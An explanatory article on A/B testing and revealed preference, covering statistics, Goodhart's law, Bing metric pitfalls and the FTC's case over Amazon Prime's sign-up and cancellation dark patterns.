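# A/B testing and user preferences: what clicks, sign-ups and watch time reveal, and what happens when products are optimised for them

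## What an A/B test measures, and what revealed and stated preferences are

An A/B test is a randomised experiment on a product's users. A company splits its users at random into two groups, shows one group the existing version (A, the control) and the other a changed version (B, the treatment), and compares what the two groups do. Medical researchers test drugs in the same way, but online tests are much cheaper because software splits the users and records the results. Kohavi and Thomke (2017), in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments*, reported that Amazon, Booking.com, Facebook, Google and Microsoft each ran more than 10,000 such tests a year.

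Companies test so much because their staff are poor at guessing what will work. In 2012 an employee of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested a longer headline for the ads on the results page. Managers gave the idea low priority, and it sat untested for more than six months until an engineer coded it and ran a test. Revenue rose by 12%, which was worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. But Kohavi and Thomke report that only 10% to 20% of experiments at Google and Bing produce a positive result.

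A positive A/B test result nearly always means that users did more of something, such as clicking, buying or staying longer. Companies commonly conclude that users want the version that produced the increase. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, from stated preferences, which are taken from what people say. When the two conflict, someone has to decide which to build the product around.

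### Random assignment and the difference in means

Usage records alone can mislead a company about why customers stay. Microsoft Office 365 subscribers who experience more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel. Heavy users run into more errors because they use the software more, and they keep paying for the same reason. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) use this example in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments, to show how a third factor can produce a misleading correlation.

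Random assignment removes this problem. The company's software typically runs each user's identifier through a fixed calculation and uses the random-looking result to assign a version. Each person sees the same version on every visit, and nothing about them influences which one they get. Both groups therefore receive nearly equal shares of heavy users, young users, bored users and every other kind. Any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the version.

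Each user has two possible outcomes, one under A and one under B, and the company sees only one of them. The treatment effect is the outcome under B minus the outcome under A, averaged over all users. The company can't calculate this directly, but if it assigns users to A or B at random, the difference between the two group averages is an unbiased estimate of it.

Suppose 100,000 users see each version. In group A 5,000 of them click (5.0%), and in group B 5,200 do (5.2%). The estimated effect is 0.2 percentage points. A different random split of the same people would have given a slightly different figure, and the standard error measures how large such variation typically is. For two proportions p_A and p_B, with n users in each group, it is

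SE = √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n ]

Here the standard error is √[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.052 × 0.948)/100,000], or 0.00098, about 0.1 percentage points. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives z, which is about 2. If the two versions had the same effect, a gap at least this wide in either direction would appear in about 4% of tests. That is below the usual 5% threshold, so the company may call the result statistically significant. But it has learned rather little about the size of the effect, because the 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to almost 0.4 percentage points.

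The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of users, so detecting small effects takes many users. The gain in the example is 4% in relative terms (5.2 against 5.0), but Kohavi, Tang and Xu put typical improvements to key metrics at 0.1% to 2%. Detecting a 1% relative gain with the same z would take sixteen times as many users, 1.6 million in each group.

A company that ran 10,000 tests of changes that had no effect would still get about 500 significant results by chance, half of them favourable. To guard against such false positives, Bing's relevance team tests a successful change a second time and counts only the second result towards its yearly target. Microsoft also runs A/A tests, which compare a version with itself and should find no significant difference about 95% of the time. These tests have exposed hundreds of invalid experiments.

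An A/B test also requires that users in one group not affect users in the other. This can fail on social networks, because a person who posts more under version B changes what friends in group A can read.

### From behaviour to satisfaction

A manager who reads the result as "users prefer B" is making two inferences. The first is that B caused more clicking than A, which random assignment justifies. The second is that people who click more are better served, and the test gives no evidence either way on that because it measured only clicks. With ten million users in each group and the same percentages, z would be about 20, but the second inference would be just as uncertain.

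An A/B test can establish that a change increases clicks without showing why. In a 2008 test that Kohavi and Thomke describe with approval, Microsoft opened Hotmail in a new browser tab when people clicked the link on the MSN home page, instead of replacing that page. About 900,000 British users took part, and those who opened Hotmail clicked 8.9% more on the MSN home page, when most changes move engagement by less than 1%. A repeat in 2010 with 2.7 million Americans gave similar results. The new version left the MSN page open behind the e-mail. Some people were presumably glad to have kept their place, and others may have come across a tab they had finished with and clicked on whatever was in it, but the click records are the same for both groups.

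The average also doesn't show how many people B put off. In the earlier example, the extra 200 clickers could be 200 people who clicked only because of B, or 1,200 such people minus 1,000 who would have clicked under A but didn't under B.

Sometimes the second inference is easy to accept. In 2013 Bing tested slightly darker blues and greens in the titles of its search results, and found that users completed their searches successfully more often and in less time. It reran the test on 32 million users and got similar results. Someone who uses a search engine wants to find something and be done, so success and speed reflect that person's goal more directly than clicks on a home page reflect a visitor's.

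### Proxy metrics, criteria and Goodhart's law

A proxy metric is an easily measured quantity used in place of one that is hard to measure, as when a video site uses watch time to estimate satisfaction. A common proxy metric is conversion, which happens when a user completes an action the company wants. If 300 of 10,000 visitors take out a subscription, the conversion rate is 3%. Conversion measures the company's goal fairly directly, but it measures the user's goal only to the extent that people subscribe to things they want.

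Since a change can improve one metric and damage another, Kohavi, Tang and Xu advise companies to choose in advance an overall evaluation criterion, the metric or weighted set of metrics that decides which version wins. It has to respond within a week or two, the length of a typical test, and also predict what the company cares about over years. These requirements can conflict. Profit responds quickly, but a company can increase it this month by raising prices and lose customers later. A search engine that judged versions by revenue alone would favour covering its pages in ads, so Bing weighs revenue against measures of user experience, including the number of sessions per user. Companies also set guardrail metrics, which must not get worse even if the main criterion improves. A team that tests a new video player for viewing time might refuse to launch any version that makes the app crash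 more often.

Even a good proxy tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once the authorities relied on them for control. Goodhart's law is usually worded more broadly: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. For example, if editors write headlines without looking at the figures, a high click-through rate (the share of an item's showings that lead to a click) may well be a sign of an interesting article. Once editors choose headlines by click-through rate, they learn to hold back the one fact the reader wants, and the rate rises while the articles stay the same. Kohavi, Tang and Xu write that companies had to move on from click-through rate because it was "too gameable".

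A little algebra shows how the damage grows. Let a version's score M be the sum of the satisfaction it adds, S, and everything else that moves the metric, E, and suppose that S and E are independent, normally distributed and average zero across the versions on trial. A version that scores M then adds, on average, satisfaction of

M × Var(S) / [Var(S) + Var(E)]

If the two variances are equal, half of a measured gain is real. If designers find so many other ways of moving the metric that Var(E) is nine times Var(S), only a tenth of the gain is real. The formula can overstate the real gain because it assumes that these other ways do users no harm. That assumption failed at Bing in 2012, when a bug that made search results worse raised both queries and revenue.

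### Revealed preference

Treating behaviour as evidence of what people want has a longer history in economics, where it also takes a stricter form. Nineteenth-century economists explained choices by utility, which they understood as pleasure and which nobody could measure. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to "start anew" by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). He would define preference by choice, without reference to the mind. The theory later took several forms. Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, finds that they share the core idea that a person who chooses A when B is available will choose B only when A is unavailable.

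That idea is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Write C(S) for the options a person is prepared to choose from a set S. In the notation of Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, the axiom is:

if a, b ∈ A ∩ B, a ∈ C(A) and b ∈ C(B), then a ∈ C(B).

Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who picks a documentary from a menu that also offers a comedy must not pick the comedy from another menu that offers both. If a person's choices from every possible menu obey the axiom, an economist can infer a ranking that would produce all of them. If the choices break the axiom, no such ranking exists.

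Inferring what the person wants from that ranking requires further assumptions. The preferences must be stable, because the economist combines choices made at different times. The person must know the options and see them as the economist does. The choice must also be deliberate, meaning that it follows the person's actual preferences. Rubinstein and Salant show how the last two assumptions can fail. An employer receives two job applications in a pile and takes the top one without reading either. An observer concludes that the employer prefers that candidate, but the employer chose by position in the pile. Search results and feeds are also presented in an order, which the company decides. In their other example, a person always picks what will make him least happy, because of some defect or a bad rule of thumb. His choices are consistent and satisfy the axiom, but the ranking they reveal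 is the reverse of his real one.

A/B tests also fit the theory badly for a simpler reason, which is that no user chooses between version A and version B. Each person sees one version, and the company compares averages across different people. Many tests also change only how the options are presented, such as the colour of a link or the length of a headline. If the same person would click under one colour but not the other, it is unclear which response shows what that person wants. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, a critique of behavioural welfare economics, considers choices that shift with factors of little or no relevance to a person's well-being, and finds it far from obvious which of the conflicting choices, if any, should count. On the strict theory, such a result is an inconsistency, but the company treats the version that scored better as the winner.

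The best-known critic of revealed preference is the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who took up the subject in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and returned to it for two decades. In "Rational Fools" (1977), a passage of which appears in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he objected that economists give a person a single preference ordering and expect it to represent his interests, his welfare, his view of what should be done and his actual choices. Sen wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". The same objection applies to a metric used both to record what users did and to measure how well the product serves them.

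Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went further and argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's aims or values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the basket or nothing, and politely takes nothing. If the basket also held an orange, she would take the apple. Her choices break the axiom, but there is nothing odd about them. She wants an apple but doesn't want to take the last one, and an observer who records only what she picked cannot know that.

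The bluntest defence of relying on choices is Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), a reply to economists who wanted to use brain research to overturn standard models. Gul and Pesendorfer argued that economics makes no claims about mental processes, so evidence about those processes cannot refute it. On their view, a theory that draws on other evidence adds something only if it predicts new choices, and then choices can test it. Textbook writers make the milder argument that choices can be observed and preferences cannot. There is also a moral argument for relying on choices. Anyone who overrules a person's choices in the name of that person's real preferences has to decide what those preferences are, which makes paternalism hard to avoid.

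Philosophers have disputed the premise. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences are real but, like electrons, cannot be observed directly, and that this view fits scientific practice better than behaviourism does. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, accepts that newer versions of the theory avoid some of Sen's criticisms, but thinks the rest still hold outside consumer choice and markets.

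Gul and Pesendorfer's argument works for A/B tests that are used to predict behaviour. A company that wants to forecast ad revenue needs to know what people will click on, and doesn't need to know their states of mind. But if it says its users are happier with version B, it is making a claim about their states of mind, which the argument doesn't support.

### Stated preference

Companies can also ask users what they prefer. Stated preferences include survey answers, star ratings, and settings such as a request to see fewer posts of some kind. They can cover options that a company doesn't offer, whereas behaviour only shows choices among the options it does. For example, a user who has never had the option of a feed without autoplaying video can still say whether she would like one.

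Survey answers are often what game theorists call cheap talk, statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker and don't commit them to anything. A subscriber who says he wants more documentaries does not have to watch any. People also like to look good, to the researcher and to themselves, so they tend to overstate their interest in serious news and understate their interest in gossip. A setting is somewhat better evidence than a survey answer, because the person then has to use the product with that setting.

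Survey results also depend on who replies. Suppose a company surveys 100,000 users, half of whom are satisfied, and 3% of the satisfied users and 1% of the dissatisfied ones respond. The company receives 1,500 satisfied answers and 500 dissatisfied ones, and reports satisfaction of 75%.

Random assignment helps with this, because a company can survey both groups of an A/B test and compare them. If version B raises true satisfaction from 50% to 52% and does not change who responds, the survey figure rises from 75% to about 76.5%, which is the right direction and close to the right size. But with some 2,000 answers in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so a real two-point gain in satisfaction gives a z of about 1 and can't be distinguished from chance. Click counts from the same 200,000 users were enough to detect a difference of 0.2 points.

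## The Bing ranking bug that raised queries and revenue

Microsoft's executives set Bing the long-term goals of increasing its share of all web searches and its revenue per search. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. In that group, distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, so a manager who saw only those two figures would have launched the change.

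People who didn't find what they wanted searched again. Microsoft counts consecutive repeats of a query within half an hour as one, so the rise came from new queries. People also clicked on more ads, because the ads were as good as before and looked better beside the worse results. Revenue rose 30% and queries rose 10%, so each query earned about 18% more (1.30 / 1.10 ≈ 1.18). Kohavi and colleagues point out that if these short-term figures were a reliable guide to the long-term goals, Bing should make its results worse on purpose.

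### Users, sessions and queries

To see what had gone wrong, they split the monthly query count into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

In an A/B test, the company decides how many people see each version, so the number of users doesn't show whether people like it. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of sessions per user rises when people come back more often. The number of queries per session usually rises when people need more attempts to find something. It can also fall because people give up, so a lower figure is good only if they still finish what they came to do.

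The invented figures below show how the total can rise while the product gets worse.

| | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working version, during the test | 1,000 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| Broken version, during the test | 1,000 | 9.6 | 2.3 | 22,080 |
| Broken version, a year after launch | 900 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 16,560 |

During the test, the broken version gains 10% in queries, although people come back 4% less often. A year after launch, some users have left and the rest search less, so total queries are 17% below their starting level. A company that judged the test by sessions per user would have rejected the broken version at once.

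Bing therefore made sessions per user the main part of its overall evaluation criterion, on the assumption that satisfied people return more often. Kohavi and colleagues do not report what the bug did to sessions per user, but they describe a bug that gave users "a really bad experience", and the affected group had still not fully recovered three months later. They would have preferred to count tasks per user, but Bing had no good way to identify a task. Someone who plans a holiday over three evenings has three sessions but arguably one task.

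Google's managers had to think about query growth too. In *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, 2019), an e-mail that became an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Google, Ben Gomes, who then ran Google's search engine, approved of it as an aim. But he also thought his side of the company was "getting too involved with ads for the good of the product and company". In testimony excerpted by Search Engine Roundtable, a search news site, he said Google could not increase queries directly except by doing a better job, and that it would never do things like turning off spelling correction. Bing's bug is a counterexample to the first claim. Turning off spelling correction would presumably also raise queries, since people who mistyped a word would have to search again.

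### Ratio metrics and the MSN module

Queries per session is also a ratio, and a ratio can change because of its denominator. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Dirty Dozen*, give an example from the MSN home page, which is made up of blocks of links, called modules, on subjects such as sport or entertainment. Microsoft moved one module up from near the bottom of the page. Clicks on it rose by 74%, but the number of times it appeared on someone's screen rose by 200%, so its click-through rate fell by 40%. The rate alone would suggest that readers had lost interest in the module.

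Suppose the module had 1,000 showings and 100 clicks before the move, a rate of 10%, and 3,000 showings and 174 clicks afterwards, a rate of 5.8%. The people who used to scroll down to it were presumably the most interested in its subject, and the move added many who were less interested. A team that judged modules by click-through rate alone could raise the rate by putting each one where only its most interested readers would look.

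The click-through rate of the whole page did not change, because clicks on the module replaced clicks on neighbouring parts of the page. Revenue rose because the module's clicks were worth more than the ones they replaced. Dmitriev and colleagues count the result as good, and it was good for Microsoft, but these figures don't show that readers were better off.

Clicks often move around a page in this way. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a test on more than 10 million Bing users in which a new background colour for ads cut revenue by 12%. People clicked elsewhere on the page, and the share who clicked on nothing did not change significantly. A team can therefore report many clicks on a new module even if everyone who clicked on it would otherwise have clicked on something else.

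Analysts like ratios because they are sensitive. A click-through rate lies between 0 and 1, so a few very heavy clickers can't distort the average the way they can distort a count. Dmitriev and colleagues advise companies to keep the ratios but also report the numerator and denominator.

Sessions per user is also a ratio, but random assignment fixes its denominator. The denominator is no longer fixed if an analyst splits users into groups by something the new version affects. In one Bing test, sessions per user rose significantly among people who had seen a "deeplink", an extra link to a page within a site, and also among people who had not, yet there was no significant change for all users together.

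An invented example shows how this can happen. Three people see deeplinks and have 10, 10 and 4 sessions, an average of 8. Two people see none and have 2 sessions each. The new version stops showing deeplinks to the person with 4 sessions, who moves to the other group. The average rises from 8 to 10 among people who see deeplinks and from 2 to about 2.7 among those who don't, although all five people have as many sessions as before.

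### Good abandonment

Someone who types "1 USD in GBP" and reads the exchange rate at the top of the results page has no reason to click. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, named this "good abandonment", meaning that the results page meets the person's need without a click or a further query. Search companies have traditionally treated a query without a click as a failure.

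The three Google researchers sampled queries that people had followed with neither a click nor another search within 24 hours. They judged that an ideal results page could have satisfied 54.8% of such queries on mobile phones and 31.8% on PCs in the United States. These are upper limits, because the researchers had only the words of the query and could not know what the person wanted. For the queries that an ideal page could have satisfied, they also checked the pages Google had actually returned. Those pages had clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of cases on mobile phones and 56% on PCs, averaged across the United States, Japan and China.

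Bing had the same difficulty. It measured how quickly people reached a successful click, defined as one after which they stayed away for at least 30 seconds, but this excluded anyone who read the answer and left without clicking. In the slide deck *Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi (2016) conceded that Bing still had no good way to measure instant answers.

Even the count of clicks can be wrong. A browser reports a click by sending a short message to the company's server, and some browsers drop the message when the next page starts to load. In 2013 several Bing teams saw abandonment fall over several months. Much of that fall came from a change of delivery network that let more of these messages arrive. The same fault affected the MSN test that opened Hotmail in a new tab. In browsers other than Internet Explorer, most of the apparent increase in clicks on the Hotmail link came from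 recording a larger share of them.

Search engines now use language models to write answers on the results page, which makes missing clicks even harder to interpret. For *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges at Microsoft watched recordings of search sessions and decided whether each query had succeeded. They rated 53.2% of the queries without a click as successful, and 6.5% of those with a click as unsuccessful. The researchers deliberately oversampled difficult sessions, so these are not the rates for ordinary searches.

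Hwang and colleagues then trained a model to predict the judges' verdicts from scrolling, time on the page, clicks and reworded queries. It classifies a query without a click as a success if, for example, the person spent time on the results, did not scan far down the page and did not reword the search. They scored the model by averaging its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so random guessing would score 0.5. On queries without a click, the model scored 0.68, which still leaves many errors, while an earlier rule scored 0.45.

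In one test of a new ranking model, the click measures clearly improved while predicted good abandonment declined. The combined measure showed no significant improvement, and Microsoft investigated further instead of launching the model.

### The headline test and the limits of sessions per user

Revenue can also rise without harming users. When Bing tested longer ad headlines in 2012, revenue climbed so fast that within hours it set off an automatic "too good to be true" alert, which usually means a bug. But Kohavi and Thomke report that the 12% gain was real and that key measures of user experience had not suffered. Since revenue rose with both the longer headlines and the broken search results, Bing could tell the good change from the bad one only by looking at how users fared.

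The same checks can be used to improve an idea as well as reject it. Bing's blog described a test of ads with extra links to several pages on the advertiser's site. The first version raised revenue but worsened the user metrics, probably because the ads took up more room. Bing then showed fewer ads per query, and the feature still earned tens of millions of dollars a year, with no measured harm to users.

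Occasionally all the metrics improve together, and behavioural tests can identify changes that serve both users and the company. Some people unknowingly install malware that inserts extra ads into the pages they visit. When Bing blocked these ads in a test on 3.8 million affected users, people found what they wanted more often and more quickly, and sessions per user and revenue both rose.

However, a finding of no harm is weaker evidence than it sounds, because sessions per user rarely moves in experiments. According to Kohavi's slides, 0.02% of experiments, or two in 10,000, improve it. A change could make people slightly less inclined to come back, and a test of one or two weeks might not show it.

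Running the test for longer does not help much. The width of the confidence interval for a percentage change is roughly proportional to

(standard deviation ÷ mean) / √(number of users)

Running a test for longer barely narrows the confidence interval for sessions per user. The test gains users, but the metric's standard deviation grows faster than its mean, which almost cancels the benefit. Kohavi and colleagues found in 2012 that the interval's width relative to the mean changed by less than 10% over 31 days. To narrow it, Bing has to put more users into the test each day, but they reported in 2014 that even Bing did not have enough traffic to make the metric sensitive.

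Rare improvements also make false alarms more likely than real successes. Suppose that 0.02% of changes truly raise sessions per user, that a test detects a real improvement 80% of the time, and that it wrongly reports an effect in 5% of the other cases. The probability that a significant result is real is then

(0.8 × 0.0002) / (0.8 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.9998) ≈ 0.003

or about one in 300. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a Bing test that improved one of the company's key satisfaction metrics with a p-value of 0.029, which means that a change with no effect would produce a gap at least that wide in about 3% of tests. That passes the usual 5% threshold, but they treat it as a borderline result. When Bing repeated the test with twice as many users, the gain vanished.

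The success measure that Hwang and colleagues built is meant to ease this problem. Across about 4,000 experiments, it gave a significant result about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user did. In 12 experiments where sessions per user had moved significantly, the new measure moved in the same direction in seven, showed no significant change in four and moved the opposite way in one. But the measure is most useful in experiments where sessions per user does not move, and in those there is no change in sessions to check it against. The judges also inferred success from what people did on screen rather than asking the searchers.

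Sessions per user can also change for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the results. The metric dropped sharply after Bing was redesigned for mobile phones. Kohavi's team traced the drop to iPhones and iPads running iOS 7, where missing code had disabled a pop-up that asked people to make Bing their default search engine. Without that prompt, people came back to Bing less often.

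The usefulness of sessions per user also depends on whether dissatisfied people can switch to another search engine. Bing's users could easily switch to Google. In 2024, an American court ruled that Google had a monopoly in general search. The court cited an internal Google study which found that the company could make its search results worse without losing revenue, according to *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block. At a company in that position, sessions per user might stay level while the results got worse.

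## Amazon Prime sign-ups that customers did not intend

A subscription is better evidence of what someone wants than a click or a repeated search only if the person knowingly agreed to pay. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, sued Amazon, accusing it of enrolling millions of people in its Prime membership without their consent. Amazon settled in 2025 for $2.5 billion.

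Prime gives members faster delivery, video and other benefits, and in 2023 it cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), Amazon judges the department that runs Prime by the number of Prime subscribers, and most new members start with a free trial that Amazon offers while they are paying for something else. The complaint presents only the FTC's side, and Amazon disputed much of it, but it quotes many internal Amazon documents.

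### The checkout screens

During checkout, Amazon showed shoppers who weren't Prime members a page they couldn't skip. In May 2018 it had an orange button at the lower right, "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping", and a less conspicuous blue link at the lower left, "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". Clicking the button started a 30-day free trial of Prime, even if the shopper then abandoned the order. The trial became a paid membership unless the shopper cancelled. The price and the automatic renewal appeared in small print at the bottom of the page.

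Dark patterns are designs that confuse or manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. The FTC found several kinds at Amazon. The wording of the blue link is "confirmshaming", which makes refusing sound foolish. On phones, many people had to scroll past the buttons to reach the terms. The order total on the last page left out the price of Prime. People who set out to buy Prime Video, a cheaper streaming service, got the full Prime membership unless they opened the plan details and changed them.

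### Tests of clearer wording

In 2018 an Amazon team tested a clearer Prime sign-up page on a small share of American shoppers. It changed the button to "Start your 30-day FREE trial" and the link to "No Thanks", and moved the price and renewal terms out of the small print. Sign-ups fell, though the public version of the complaint omits the figures. Executives then met to discuss how many sign-ups Amazon was "willing to lose in order to prevent unintended Prime Signup".

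According to the FTC, two departments with different metrics disagreed about the changes. The Prime department, which was responsible for subscriber numbers, opposed them, while support came from a design department that Amazon judged partly by how many customer frustrations it removed. The Prime department ended the project, and in 2019 Russell Grandinetti, a senior executive with authority over both departments, allowed improvements only "while not hurting signups".

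In September 2020, Amazon introduced similar changes across the United States, replacing the link with a "No thanks" button. Subscriptions fell again. By November it was clear that Prime would miss its financial goals, and in December executives decided to restore the old pages permanently.

Some of Prime's staff thought Amazon was misreading its tests. In a 2020 memo they called its approach "short sighted", because it compared every new page with the number of sign-ups under the existing one. That number included people who had joined by mistake, so a page that prevented mistakes was bound to do worse in the comparison.

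The drop in sign-ups estimates how many the old wording caused. It doesn't measure how many were mistakes, since some people may have understood the old page and joined because it made free delivery sound attractive.

### Cancelling

Cancelling Prime was much harder than joining, so Amazon's membership figures still included some people who had noticed that they joined by mistake. Amazon introduced the cancellation process in 2016 and named it "Iliad", which the FTC took as a reference to Homer's epic about the long Trojan War.

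Joining Prime took one or two clicks, and cancelling on a computer took at least six. A member had to find the Prime page, open a menu and click "End Membership", which led to a page about the benefits they had used. The next page offered other payment plans. The last page had five choices, and only the fifth ended the membership at once. An internal working group found that some people left partway through, thinking they had already cancelled.

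Judge John Chun reviewed the evidence in a 2025 *Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. Until October 2022, the button that took American members from the first page of the cancellation process to the second had labels such as "Cancel My Benefits", although clicking it did not cancel anything. One internal document described the project's aim as improving Amazon's ability "to retain members who attempt to cancel". There was also evidence that many people who started to cancel but didn't finish used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days. A retention metric would count all of them as members who had chosen to stay.

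### Amazon's defence and the settlement

Amazon employees testified that only a small number of customers had joined unintentionally. The company's experts argued that shoppers are used to seeing a bright button beside a plain link and understand what each does. Amazon also pointed out that members could cancel by phone, chat or e-mail. Transport Topics' *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC’s Prime Cancellation Claims Opens* reports that Amazon's lawyer accused the government at trial of a "cherry-picked" reading of internal documents. The lawyer also cited data showing that cancelling took about 40 seconds. If that figure covers only completed cancellations, it excludes customers who started to cancel but gave up.

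American law requires a company that sells subscriptions that renew automatically online to disclose the terms clearly before it takes billing details, get the customer's informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to cancel. On 17 September 2025 Judge Chun ruled that Amazon had broken this law by taking billing details before it disclosed the terms. He found that both sides had enough evidence for a jury to decide whether the disclosures were clear, customers had given informed consent, and cancelling was simple.

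Amazon and the FTC settled on the fourth day of the trial, before the jury reached a verdict, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). The FTC announced a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people. The refunds work out to about $43 per person, or just under three months of fees. The 35 million includes people who had trouble cancelling as well as those who joined unintentionally, so it is not a count of mistaken sign-ups.

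Amazon must now give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime, state the cost and the renewal terms prominently, and let members cancel by the same method they used to join. Amazon maintained that it and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*). It also said that the required process was largely the one it already used.

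### When a conversion shows a preference

A completed sign-up doesn't show that a customer wanted the subscription unless they knew what they were choosing and could refuse about as easily as accept.

A shopper who sees "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" may think the choice is between free and paid delivery, while Amazon records a choice between joining Prime and not joining. The click reveals a preference for free delivery, which nearly everyone has. Revealed preference theory assumes that the chooser and the observer see the same options, but here the shopper and Amazon may see different ones.

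The effort of refusing matters too. Let v be what the membership is worth to a person after subtracting its price, and let a and r be the effort of accepting and of refusing, all in dollars. A well-informed person accepts if

v − a > −r, or equivalently v > a − r

If accepting and refusing take the same effort, accepting shows that v, the membership's net value to the customer, is positive. If refusing takes extra effort that the customer would pay $2 to avoid, accepting shows only that v is above −$2, and some of the people who accept would be better off without the membership. Someone who misunderstands the page acts on a mistaken idea of v, so their acceptance isn't evidence of its true value.

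Nobody expects the two buttons to be identical, and shops have always promoted what they sell. Measuring how much an unequal design changes people's choices requires an experiment.

### Randomising people to manipulative offers

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered 1,963 American adults a data protection service, free at first and then for a monthly fee. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the offer, and told people only at the end that the service did not exist.

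The neutral version had two buttons, "Accept" and "Decline". The mild version recommended accepting and put refusal behind "Other options", where people had to state that they did not want to protect their data. In the aggressive version, people also had to wait through pages about identity theft before they could refuse, and then answer a confusingly worded question about whether they were sure.

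| Version of the offer | Share who accepted |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.3% |
| Mildly manipulative | 25.8% |
| Aggressively manipulative | 41.9% |

With roughly 650 people in each group, the gap between the aggressive and neutral versions gives a z-score of about 13. The service was the same in every group, so the extra acceptances came from the design of the offer. A company that judged the test by conversion would still launch the aggressive version.

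Luguri and Strahilevitz also varied the monthly fee at random between $2.99 and $8.99. Tripling the price made no significant difference to how many people accepted. If people had been weighing the service against its cost, fewer should have accepted at the higher price. Some may have ignored the fee because they planned to cancel before the first charge, but that would not explain why so many more people accepted the manipulative versions.

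Afterwards, people who had seen the aggressive version were in a worse mood than the others, but those who had seen the mild version were not, even though it had more than doubled acceptances. A company that relied on complaints or a mood survey to detect manipulation would therefore catch the aggressive design but miss the mild one. The mild version also worked better on people with less education.

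In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the techniques separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it laborious to refuse were especially effective. Amazon's checkout and cancellation pages had features resembling hidden information and laborious refusal.

The online survey respondents may have been in a hurry to finish, so the percentages may not carry over to a real checkout. They also don't show what any one person wanted. Strahilevitz and three colleagues addressed that problem in a later experiment, *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Dark Patterns?*, by asking people to choose the most private settings on a video-streaming site. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, several manipulative designs still led many of them to give up information. Because the researchers had set the goal, they could count those choices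 as mistakes. The study concerns privacy settings, so it adds to the 2021 acceptance rates for a paid service without replacing them.

### Counting unintended sign-ups

Companies can check after a sign-up whether the customer intended it, and Amazon did this in several ways. Between November 2018 and February 2019, it surveyed people who were cancelling Prime, and one of the reasons they could give was "I did not mean to sign up for Amazon Prime". In 2020, it estimated how many members didn't know they had subscribed. It also studied how long people took to call customer service about an unintended membership, using categories that went up to people it had charged twelve times.

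Each of these measures has gaps:

- **Refund requests and complaints** are fairly clear evidence of a mistake, but they miss everyone who hasn't noticed the charge. Amazon customers expect to see Amazon on their card statements, so a fee for Prime is easy to overlook.
- **Early cancellation** also includes people who knowingly took a free trial and decided against paying, and a difficult cancellation process lowers the count.
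- **Unused subscriptions** can reveal people who never noticed that they had joined. But some people deliberately subscribe to things they end up not using, and a Prime member can get free delivery without having thought about the membership.

Retention is even weaker evidence. According to the FTC, Neil Lindsay, who then ran Prime, told designers that people who joined unknowingly would see what a great programme it was and stay. Some probably did, but a count of subscribers does not distinguish members who stay because they like Prime from those who have never noticed the charge.

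To include these measures in an A/B test, a company has to track both groups for longer than the usual week or two, because with a 30-day free trial, a two-week test ends before anyone has paid. The company should also count refunds and cancellations per shopper who saw each page, not per subscriber, because the wording affects who subscribes.

A short survey can fill some of the gaps. Suppose a company shows each page to 100,000 shoppers, and the next day asks 1,000 new subscribers from each group whether they have joined a subscription that renews automatically. Suppose also that everyone replies. The figures below are invented.

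| | Old page | Clearer page |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups | 5,000 | 4,100 |
| Share of subscribers who know they joined | 80% | 96% |
| Estimated sign-ups by people who know | 4,000 | 3,936 |

The clearer page gets 900 fewer sign-ups in total, a difference nearly ten times the standard error. It gets 64 fewer sign-ups from people who know they joined, but the standard error of that difference is about 106, so the test detects no loss of these subscribers. If 80% of the people who signed up had known they joined under both pages, the clearer page would have lost 720 of these subscribers, and the company would have good reason to look for better wording.

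The company could make informed sign-ups its main criterion and use refund requests as a guardrail metric. It would also have to make cancelling easy in both groups, since cancellation counts leave out people who want to cancel but can't find out how.

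## Advertising and notifications whose costs appear after months

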